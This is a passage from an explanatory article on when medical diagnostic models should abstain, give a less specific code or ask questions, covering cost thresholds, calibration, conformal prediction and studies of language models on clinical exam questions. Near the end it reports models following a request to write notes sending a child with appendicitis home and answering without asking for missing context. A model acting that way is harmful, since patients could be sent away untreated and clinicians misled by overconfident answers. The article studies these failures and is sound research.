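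*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads a brain scan and assigns a probability of 33% to each of three malignant tumours. If the model can only name one tumour or abstain, it abstains at any cut-off above 33%, and nobody learns that the tumour is almost certainly malignant. The paper's rule, called climbing, starts at the most likely exact label and moves up the tree until the probability reaches the cut-off. In tests on 1,115 image models, climbing improved a combined measure of errors and retained information by about 15% on average compared with outright abstention.

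Another method sets the cut-off using a target accuracy instead of costs. For each case in a set with known answers, the algorithm finds the lowest cut-off at which the model's answer would have been correct. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If new patients resemble the old ones, the model meets the target on average, but its accuracy for a rare condition could be far lower.

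Using a single cut-off for every level can also discard useful detail. Suppose the cut-off is 81%, and the patient has an 85% chance of a depressive episode and, if so, a 90% chance that it is moderate. The probability of a moderate episode is 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%, which is below the cut-off, so the model would fall back to "depressive episode" and omit the severity. With the penalties in the example, that raises the expected penalty from 0.193 to 0.32.

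Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, return to penalties for wrong answers. For each permitted answer, they multiply the probability of every possible diagnosis by the penalty for giving that answer if the diagnosis is true, add up the results, and choose the answer with the lowest total. The depression example uses the same calculation on a small scale, and Plaud and colleagues worked out a faster method for large trees. In their image tests, the gain over common shortcuts was mostly 1% to 5%, because the methods agree whenever one label is clearly the most likely. The gain grew as they blurred the images. A medical record with missing details resembles a blurred image, so the choice of rule may matter more in diagnosis.

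Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, applied the idea to written answers. Their method splits a text into individual claims, asks the language model for its confidence in each, and has it write increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones. The method then keeps the most specific version that passes the cut-off. Across five models, this improved the balance between errors and lost information by up to 35.61% compared with deleting doubtful claims. The texts were biographies and other factual answers, and the researchers say that medical text needs its own measures of error and information.

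### When a missed case costs more than a false one

So far, the penalty for abstaining has been 0.35 whether or not the patient has a depressive episode. But leaving a real episode unnamed may do more harm than naming one that isn't there. Suppose the penalty for abstaining is m for a patient who has an episode and still 0.35 for one who doesn't. The unspecified code then has a lower expected penalty than abstention when the probability of an episode is above 0.65/(0.45 + m).

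| Cost of abstaining when the patient has an episode | Name the family above |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 57% |
| 1, as bad as a false diagnosis | 45% |
| 2, twice as bad as a false diagnosis | 27% |

If a false diagnosis instead has a penalty of 2 and abstaining has a penalty of 0.35 for everyone, the cut-off rises to 92%. The right value of m depends largely on how soon a clinician follows up. If nobody does, m equals the full penalty for a missed diagnosis.

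None of this changes the 60% cut-off for severity, since both codes name the episode. But a single cut-off no longer works if understating the severity is worse than overstating it. Suppose the penalty for wrongly answering "moderate" is 0.8 when the episode is severe and 0.3 when it is mild, and the penalty for leaving the severity open is 0.2. At a 65% chance of a moderate episode, the model should leave the severity open if the other 35% is all severe (an expected penalty of 0.28 for naming it) and name it if the other 35% is all mild (0.105). Plaud and colleagues deal with unequal penalties by finding two limits. With these penalties, the model should always name the severity when the chance of a moderate episode is above 75% and never when it is below 33%. It needs the full calculation only between those limits.

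### Detail that changes treatment

In medicine, the harm a diagnosis can do comes largely from the treatment that follows it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can treat, test or do neither. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

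The testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold both build on a simpler threshold for when no test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is the harm of treating a person without the disease and benefit is the benefit of treating a person with it. If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 20%. If the doctor can first conduct a free, harmless interview that detects 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 80% of well ones, the testing threshold is about 5% and the test-treatment threshold is about 67%.

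The example patient, at 85%, is above both. Even a negative interview would leave a 41% chance of a depressive episode, which still justifies treatment. Another interview to confirm the episode would therefore not change the decision to treat, but questions about its severity could affect the choice of treatment. A system that always asks the most informative question, like the one with the 95% limit, may ask questions that don't affect the patient's care.

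Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that these formulas lead to too little testing because they treat every result as positive or negative, when many tests give a score. Depression questionnaires usually give scores, so a builder who uses the formulas with them should expect the model to stop asking questions too early.

Severity affects the treatment of depression. *Depression in adults*, the guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has separate sections for new episodes of "less severe" and "more severe" depression. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, explains that "less severe" used to be called mild, while "more severe" covers what used to be called moderate and severe. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, antidepressants should not be the routine first treatment for less severe depression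 unless the patient prefers them.

For this decision, confusing mild with moderate therefore matters more than confusing moderate with severe. Suppose the patient's episode has a 45% chance of being moderate, 40% of being severe and 15% of being mild. No single severity reaches 60%, but "moderate or severe" reaches 85%, which is enough to choose the right section of the guideline. ICD-11 has no code for that answer, so the model could record 6A70.5 and put "probably moderate or severe" in the text. Other decisions need other groupings, and NICE has a separate section for psychotic depression. How much each error matters also needs checking when guidelines change. In October 2025, for instance, NICE amended its advice on the first treatment for less severe depression (*Update information*).

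Low back pain is a contrasting case. NICE advises against routine scans for it outside specialist settings, and says even specialists should consider a scan only if the result is likely to change management. If a more exact diagnosis would not change the treatment, an unspecified answer does almost no harm. With a penalty of 0.02 for lost detail and 0.5 for naming the wrong cause, a model should name a cause only if that cause has a probability above 96%.

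### Disagreement about costs

All these cut-offs depend on how much weight each kind of error gets, and people disagree about that. de Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment gave a threshold of about a 2% to 3% probability of tuberculosis, but most clinicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Regret seems to explain part of the difference, since clinicians gave more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding regret and financial cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still well below the professionals' intuitive threshold of 52.5%.

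It is hard to say which figure a builder should use. The low one does not account for something clinicians care about, and using the high one could leave many patients with a deadly disease untreated. *The threshold model revisited* notes that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's own values. It also warns that the model counts some harms twice if the definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent. This double counting could occur with depression, because its definition includes impaired functioning.

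Deferring a case also affects people differently. The patient waits, the clinician loses time, and an insurer may pay for another visit. If these people would choose different cut-offs, no formula can determine whose should count. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need to specify costs by limiting how many cases the model may reject. This is practical when a clinic knows how many referrals it can handle, but it hides the disagreement without resolving it, because every limit implies some cost of abstaining.

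A sensitivity analysis, which changes one penalty at a time, can show whether the disagreement matters. For the patient with probabilities of 85% and 45%, the best answer changes from the unspecified code to abstention if the penalty for abstaining drops from 0.35 to below 0.32, or if the penalty for lost detail rises from 0.2 to above about 0.24. People could easily disagree by that much. When the chance of a moderate episode is 90%, the specific code remains best unless the penalty for abstaining is below 0.193 or the penalty for lost detail is below 0.05. A builder can send cases like the first to a clinician and let the model answer cases like the second.

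A decision curve compares whole models in a similar way. It expresses the relative harms of missed cases and false diagnoses as a threshold t, the probability of illness at which naming the disorder and not naming it are equally good. At a threshold of 20%, for example, one missed case is as bad as four false diagnoses. The net benefit is the number of correct diagnoses minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false ones. The table shows this calculation for the bold and cautious models from the invented example of 100 patients, 40 of whom had a depressive disorder.

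| Threshold | Bold model | Cautious model | Diagnosing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.1 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| 22% | 23.6 | 22.3 | 23.1 |
| 30% | 17.1 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| 50% | −8.0 | 18.0 | −20.0 |

Diagnosing everyone is best below a threshold of 20%, the bold model only from 20% to 24%, and the cautious model from 24% to 80%. Two people who set the threshold at 30% and 60% can therefore agree on the cautious model while still disagreeing about the threshold. In the table, the cautious model gets no credit for ill patients whom a clinician later diagnoses.

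No single threshold suits every condition. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of patients with HIV in South Africa that put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 79.6% for a stable hospital patient, 3.4% for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the threshold changes as a patient gets better or worse, and that researchers have not agreed on how best to set it.

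A model can have a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed this to reduce the damage from errors in a model's probabilities, but it also helps when mistakes about some conditions do more harm than mistakes about others. For a dangerous condition, the cut-off for warning a clinician should be much lower than the cut-off for recording a diagnosis. A 5% chance of meningitis justifies an urgent check but not an entry in the patient's record. Since 19 out of 20 warnings at that probability would be false, such low cut-offs make sense only for a short list of conditions in which delay is dangerous and a clinician can check quickly.

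## Measuring the model's confidence

Every cut-off in the depression example depended on the model's probabilities being right. A language model does not automatically attach a probability to its diagnosis, so the builder has to get one by reading the model's internal probabilities, asking the model how sure it is, or counting how often repeated answers or different models agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities but give poorly calibrated confidence when asked, or the reverse.

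### Four signals and their costs

An image classifier gives every permitted answer a probability. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Averaging these probabilities over a whole diagnosis can overstate the model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" that took five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first, "Ant", but the rest were almost fully predictable from it, so the average was 0.754. If the model instead chooses from a lettered list of diagnoses, the builder can compare the probabilities of the letters directly.

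A model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer, but users can see them only if the provider releases them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained them from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but not from GPT-5. The probabilities may also be less reliable in chatbots, since *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that they get worse after a model is trained to match human preferences.

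Any model can give its confidence as a number. This takes a few more words, or a second call if the model reviews its answer first. The numbers tend to be too high, and rewording the request does little to correct them. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested fairly small models on questions about medical images and found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration. Asking the same question repeatedly worked better but took more computation.

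The builder groups repeated answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups, usually as entropy. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits. Six answers of "moderate episode", three of "mild" and one of "severe" have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. All ten of these answers are depressive episodes, so the entropy at the family level is 0. Measuring agreement at each level of the tree shows which part of the diagnosis is in doubt.

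A model can also give the same wrong answer ten times. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* points out that agreement between repeated answers reflects how likely the model is to give that answer, which can differ from how likely the patient is to have the disease, particularly when the disease is rare. A second model may reveal the mistake, unless both models learned it from similar data.

| Signal | Extra cost | Available from a closed commercial model? |
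|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | Almost none | Only if the provider releases them |
| Stated confidence | A few words or a second call | Yes |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Often ten or more calls | Yes |
| Disagreement among models | One call for each added model | Yes |

### Calibration overall and by specialty

To check calibration, a builder groups answers by the model's confidence and counts how many in each group were right. The table shows this check for 600 invented answers, half in cardiology and half in psychiatry.

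| Model's confidence | Correct overall | Correct in cardiology | Correct in psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 68 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| 85% | 170 of 200 (85%) | 94 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| 95% | 190 of 200 (95%) | 99 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

This model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident in psychiatry and underconfident in cardiology. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0 overall but 7 percentage points in each specialty. A model that is 85% confident in a depressive episode would name it, because the earlier cut-off was 81%. Only 76% of psychiatric answers given with that confidence are right, so the model should abstain. A builder with enough psychiatric cases can correct this by replacing a confidence of 85% with 76% in that specialty.

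Calibration alone does not make a confidence signal useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70%, it is calibrated, but its confidence scores give no way to choose which answers to defer. AUROC measures the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for random scores.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured both properties on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 clinical specialties. They tested ten open models and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Agreement across ten answers was the best signal overall. Its AUROC for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the average token probability. A signal that needs less computation reached 0.79 by counting the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of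 "Wait" in the model's written reasoning. This method requires visible reasoning, which the GPT models did not provide, and some answers already known to be right or wrong to fit the formula.

The best model depended on the specialty and the measure. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, a far smaller Llama model had the best AUROC despite answering only 51% of questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered at least 90% of questions correctly in both clinical psychology and gastroenterology, but its AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. In speech-language pathology it answered 31% correctly, little better than guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 0.50, so a cut-off on its confidence would have been useless.

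The 11 specialties did not include psychiatry, and newer models have since overtaken all those tested. The method of checking each specialty separately is therefore more useful to a builder than the ranking of models. Testoni and Calixto also suggest combining models with different strengths.

### Confidence when information is missing

A model's confidence should fall when it has less information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this with five models and 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, stayed above 97% while getting about half the questions right. Only GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy, at about 80% and 83%.

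The warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. The researchers, however, conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty.

In their second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." The table shows four of the five models. The fifth, LLaMA-3-8B, chose the new option least often, in 15.6% of cases.

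| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was about 12 points lower than on the original questions. Withholding every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 31% of GPT-4o's and almost none of Mistral-7B's. It would also have withheld many correct answers, because GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only about 81%. Mistral-7B's token probabilities averaged 65.7%, so they were less inflated than its stated confidence.

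This is still an imperfect test of missing clinical information, because the questions kept all their clinical facts and lacked only the right option. "Insufficient information" was therefore not strictly a true answer. For unspecified diagnoses, a better test would delete the severity from a patient's record. The model's confidence in "moderate episode" should then fall, while its confidence in "depressive episode" should stay the same.

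### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence signal into a set of codes that contains the true one at a rate the builder chooses, such as 90%. It needs a calibration set, which consists of cases with trusted diagnoses that the model did not learn from. Testoni and Calixto used a version that works with repeated answers:

1. Get 20 answers from the model for each calibration case and find the share that match the true diagnosis.
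2. Subtract that share from 1. The score is high if the model rarely gave the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at the 90% point as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, get 20 answers, score each code in the same way, and keep every code at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the example patient has had an interview that did not cover severity.

| Code | Share of answers | Score | In the set? |
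|---|---|---|---|
| Single episode, moderate | 9 of 20 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Single episode, mild | 5 of 20 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Single episode, severe | 4 of 20 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Recurrent depressive disorder | 2 of 20 | 0.90 | No |

The mild, moderate and severe episodes in the set share a parent, single episode depressive disorder. The natural fallback is therefore 6A70.5, which leaves the severity unspecified. The parent is correct whenever the set contains the true code, so it is correct at least as often as the chosen rate. If the set also contained recurrent depression, the fallback would be 6A7Z. If it contained "no disorder", no depressive code would cover the whole set, and the model should ask for more information or abstain.

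A model can't give such a middle answer without a tree of codes. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will survive. If its prediction set contains both survival and death, the model flags the case for a clinician.

The 90% is an average over many patients like those in the calibration set, not the chance that the set for a particular patient contains the true code. If the sets contain the true code for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions but only 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the average is still 90%. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, as *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does for three courses of sepsis. Each diagnosis then needs enough calibration cases of its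 own, which are difficult to find for rare diseases.

The guarantee also does not set a level of accuracy for the cases in which the set has only one code. The system would give a specific diagnosis in those cases, so a builder should check their accuracy separately.

The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases, for example because the system has moved to another hospital. It also fails after an update to the model, because the old scores no longer describe it. Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the sets would still contain the recorded code at the chosen rate. In American records from before October 2021, that code might be F32.9 for a patient who never had major depression.

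Testoni and Calixto tested three models on the six most common specialties, with a target that the sets of answers include the right one for 90% of questions. The sets did so for 93.8% of questions with DeepSeek-R1-70B, 90.1% with a biomedical Llama model and 85.5% with Llama-3.1-70B. The biomedical model met the target overall but reached only 86.2% in infectious diseases.

### Sending uncertain cases to a second model

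A confidence signal can also be used to choose which cases get more computation. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns ICD-10 codes to short diagnosis texts in Russian. A small model first lists ten candidate codes. A gate then predicts whether a large language model is likely to improve the choice. If so, the language model picks one of the ten. A final step chooses between this result and a reordering of the list that needs no language model.

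On 1,511 test cases, the lightweight model's first choice was wrong 25.68% of the time. The full system cut this to 16.81% while calling the language model for 31.97% of cases. Calling it for every case gave a higher error rate, 19.59%, presumably because the language model sometimes replaced a correct code with a wrong one.

This system still answers every case, and it cannot choose the correct code when that code is missing from the ten candidates, which happened in about 7% of cases. Its errors are still concentrated in rare groups of codes. Kopanichuk and colleagues also warn against reading its raw confidence as a probability. The system predicts only the first three characters of a code. For depression, that is F32, which covers mild, moderate and severe episodes, so the test doesn't show whether the gate could detect a missing severity. A diagnostic system could use a similar gate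 to send cases to a clinician, but the builder would have to train it on cases where a clinician's review had helped.

### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

A model's high confidence can be unjustified if the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange recalls models giving such patients the same confidence score as textbook cases. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, checks whether a patient is unfamiliar before it calculates their risk.

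*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER works. Every hour, COMPOSER condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, then compares the list with two stored collections of examples, one with sepsis and one without. For each collection, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If that share is 5% or less in both, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Faulty data, many missing measurements or a new kind of patient can all cause this. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to reject unfamiliar input, whereas in the depression example the method produced a set of possible answers.

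The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from two American health systems. It labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with sepsis. False alarms were 77% to 85% lower than with comparison models. COMPOSER also handled old and missing measurements differently from the simpler models, so the indeterminate label may explain only part of that reduction.

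*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) then studied its use in two emergency departments in San Diego, where nurses received an alert when a patient's score passed a threshold. The study included 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alerts began and 1,152 from the five months after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, with a range of 9.8% to 13.0%. The actual death rate in the earlier period was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated reduction depends on the prediction that the rate would have risen without the alerts.

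The study did not randomly assign patients to care with or without the alerts, and every department had them during the later period, so something else may have lowered mortality. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew they were being observed. They also note that mortality improved at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

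The study also cannot show whether abstaining helped, because it did not compare COMPOSER with a version without the indeterminate label. Alerts appeared only for high scores, so a nurse probably saw no difference between an indeterminate case and a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues had already acknowledged that it was unclear how users should treat the two differently. They suggested separating out indeterminate cases with many missing measurements, for which a clinician could order more tests.

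Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe a later version, COMPOSER-LLM, that uses a language model for borderline scores. The system sends an alert directly when the score is above 0.75. When the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. It looks for each sign three times and keeps the majority answer. A separate formula then ranks the conditions, and the system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

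In a test on 754 emergency visits, positive predictive value rose from 25.1% with the original COMPOSER to 58.2% with the new version, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gain. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. Staff did not see the alerts, so the test could not measure any effect on patients.

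## Instructing the model to abstain or ask

Calibrating a confidence signal requires trusted cases and often many extra calls. A simpler design is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it may abstain, and to let the model decide when. This works with any commercial model, but the builder no longer sets the cut-off directly. The cut-off depends on the wording of the prompt, and the builder has to test the prompt to find it.

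Most tests of abstention start from exam questions, which models answer very well. Vals AI's *MedQA*, a leaderboard for questions based on the US medical licensing exam, no longer adds models because scores have levelled off, with the best above 96% in April 2026. Researchers make such questions unanswerable by deleting either a key fact or the correct option.

### Exam questions with an "abstain" option

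*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called MedAbstain, which has about 2,000 questions, half from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions, with and without an "abstain" option and with and without its most important clue. GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed the clues. The table shows results on AMBOSS for models that answered directly and saw no worked examples.

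| Model | Correct on the original question | Abstained, clue present | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

A useful model would abstain often when the clue was missing and rarely otherwise. GPT-4.1 never abstained when given the option, even though removing the clue cut its accuracy from 74.4% to 59.6%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but only about 9 percentage points more often when the clue was missing. The clue made no difference for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

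The instructions may explain many of the zeros. Machcha and colleagues told the models that only one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" to select it, without mentioning abstention. They also tried showing the models four solved examples first, some with "abstain" as the right answer. On questions without the clue, this raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 10.6% to 29.1%, lowered Qwen3-14B's from 31.4% to 15.1%, and left the GPT models' rates at zero.

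Some questions can still be answered after a clue is removed. Human annotators looked at 49 of the altered questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models in this check abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11, so under-abstention was far more common than over-abstention.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty more than removing the clue does. But they measure uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set, which can grow simply because there is one more answer to include. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step, adding the option increased the average set by exactly one answer, from 5.71 to 6.71.

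Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, gave models much clearer permission to abstain. For their test, MedQAbstain, they removed the correct answer, added the option "I abstain", and presented the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. A model that picks a diagnosis without seeing the question can only be guessing or using hints in the options.

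### Premature closure in five leading models

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it on 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws its questions from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and mixed the two halves. The plain prompt let the model abstain. A stricter version required it to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows the false-action rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model chose an option anyway.

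| Model | MedQA, plain prompt | MedQA, added rule | AfriMed-QA, plain prompt | AfriMed-QA, added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

Adding one rule lowered the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on the questions that still had a correct option. Grok 3 improved the most but lost more accuracy on those questions, so the rule partly made it more reluctant to answer any question. Presacan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in psychiatric notes.

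The rule in the prompt ended with "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." In Chow's rule, this amounts to setting the penalty for abstaining to zero, so a model that followed it would answer only when certain, no matter how long the patient then had to wait for a clinician. A developer could instead put a calculated confidence threshold in the prompt, such as 81%, but a model whose stated confidence is too high would still answer too often.

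### Wording, model size and reasoning

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested how the wording of the abstention option affects how often models choose it. They gave 17 models two sets of exam questions and a set of real cases from the medical journal JAMA, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases, this option appeared with three wrong answers, so random guessing would pick it 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

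Guo and colleagues treat the three phrases as different ways to do the same thing, and suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. But the phrases also differ in meaning. "None of the Above" is the correct answer to a question whose correct option has been removed. A model that recognizes that the three remaining answers are wrong has no reason to say "I don't know". "No disorder" differs from abstention in the same way in a list of permitted diagnoses, so a builder should define each option in the prompt.

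When the researchers added an "I don't know" option alongside "None of the Above", wrong answers did not reliably fall. On average, the models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and chose a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. The extra option had inconsistent effects on GPT-5.2. When the model answered directly, wrong choices fell by 2 percentage points on MedQA and rose by 3 on the JAMA cases. When it reasoned step by step, they rose by 7 points on MedQA and fell by 6 on the JAMA cases.

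Larger models are more accurate, but their rate of correct abstention does not rise to match. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two rates the "humility deficit" and report that it tends to widen with size. Part of this is arithmetic, since the gap widens whenever accuracy rises and abstention stays the same. GPT-5.2 abstained more than the older GPT-4o on the JAMA cases, at about 50% against 30%. Size alone does not predict how often a model abstains. In Machcha and colleagues' test on AMBOSS questions without the clue, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained 10%, 26%, 45% and 21% of the time.

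Reasoning has a small and mixed effect on abstention. Asking the models to reason step by step raised correct abstention by 8.5, 4.0 and 2.4 percentage points on Guo and colleagues' three question sets. Machcha and colleagues found almost no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen's built-in "thinking mode" slightly reduced abstention.

Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to please users causes the reluctance, and doubt that better prompts can easily remove it. Handler and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt can remove a good part of the problem, but that a lot of it remains. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so builders should measure the rates again on the model they use.

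### What a question without its answer cannot show

Tests that remove the correct option share a weakness with Tahermazandarani and colleagues' second experiment, because they leave all the patient's facts in place. Suppose a question describes a clear moderate depressive episode and offers only "mild", "severe" and "recurrent". A model that picks "severe" is wrong, but its error is little evidence of what it would do with a record that doesn't mention severity. The right answer for that record may be 6A70.5 (unspecified severity), and none of these tests included an unspecified category.

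The options also help the model find the diagnosis. *ROUNDS* gave seven models 1,035 cases with and without a list of options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the list and 57.0% without it. On one set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without them. A prompt that works well on multiple-choice questions may therefore let through many more errors when the model has to name the disease itself.

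Handler et al. and Guo et al. also fixed the share of unanswerable questions. In a clinic, that share depends on which patients come in and how well staff keep the records. A doctor would often start by asking a follow-up question, but an exam question has nobody to answer it.

Handler and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using 861 health conversations from HealthBench, for which doctors had written scoring criteria. In 181 of these conversations, doctors had judged that important context was missing but nothing suggested danger. With a plain prompt, the models answered without asking for that context in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of them. The models did much better when there were signs of danger. In 180 other conversations, where context was missing and the situation might be urgent, they failed to send the patient for proper care in only 5% to 36%.

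The example patient fits the first group, since nothing in the record sounds alarming. The prompts partly explain the high rates in that group. The plain prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response. The safer prompt told the model to express uncertainty when it lacked information but did not tell it to ask questions, even though the scoring counted any direct answer without a question as premature. The safer prompt lowered the overall rate by only 4 to 8 points. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate and was also the main judge of the answers, although a second model agreed with its judgments fairly well.

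Models can also comply with an unsafe request even when the prompt permits them to abstain. One of 191 queries that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. Four of the five models complied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all the queries, the models gave guidance they should have withheld in 59% to 91% of cases with the plain prompt and 51% to 82% with the safer one. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on these queries but had the highest false-action rate on the exam questions, so a builder can't choose a model for one kind of test by its results on the other.

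### Decide, ask or defer

A model that abstains may be missing a fact that the patient could supply in a minute, or it may be facing a case that needs a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models a separate action for each. They took 50 invented patients from DDXPlus, a synthetic set of diagnostic cases, and showed each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, which makes 200 records. The model saw a list of possible diseases but no sign of how much evidence was hidden. It worked in up to three steps:

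1. The model chose to name a disease, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician.
2. If it asked, it saw the questions whose answers were still hidden and picked one. The answer came straight from the patient's file.
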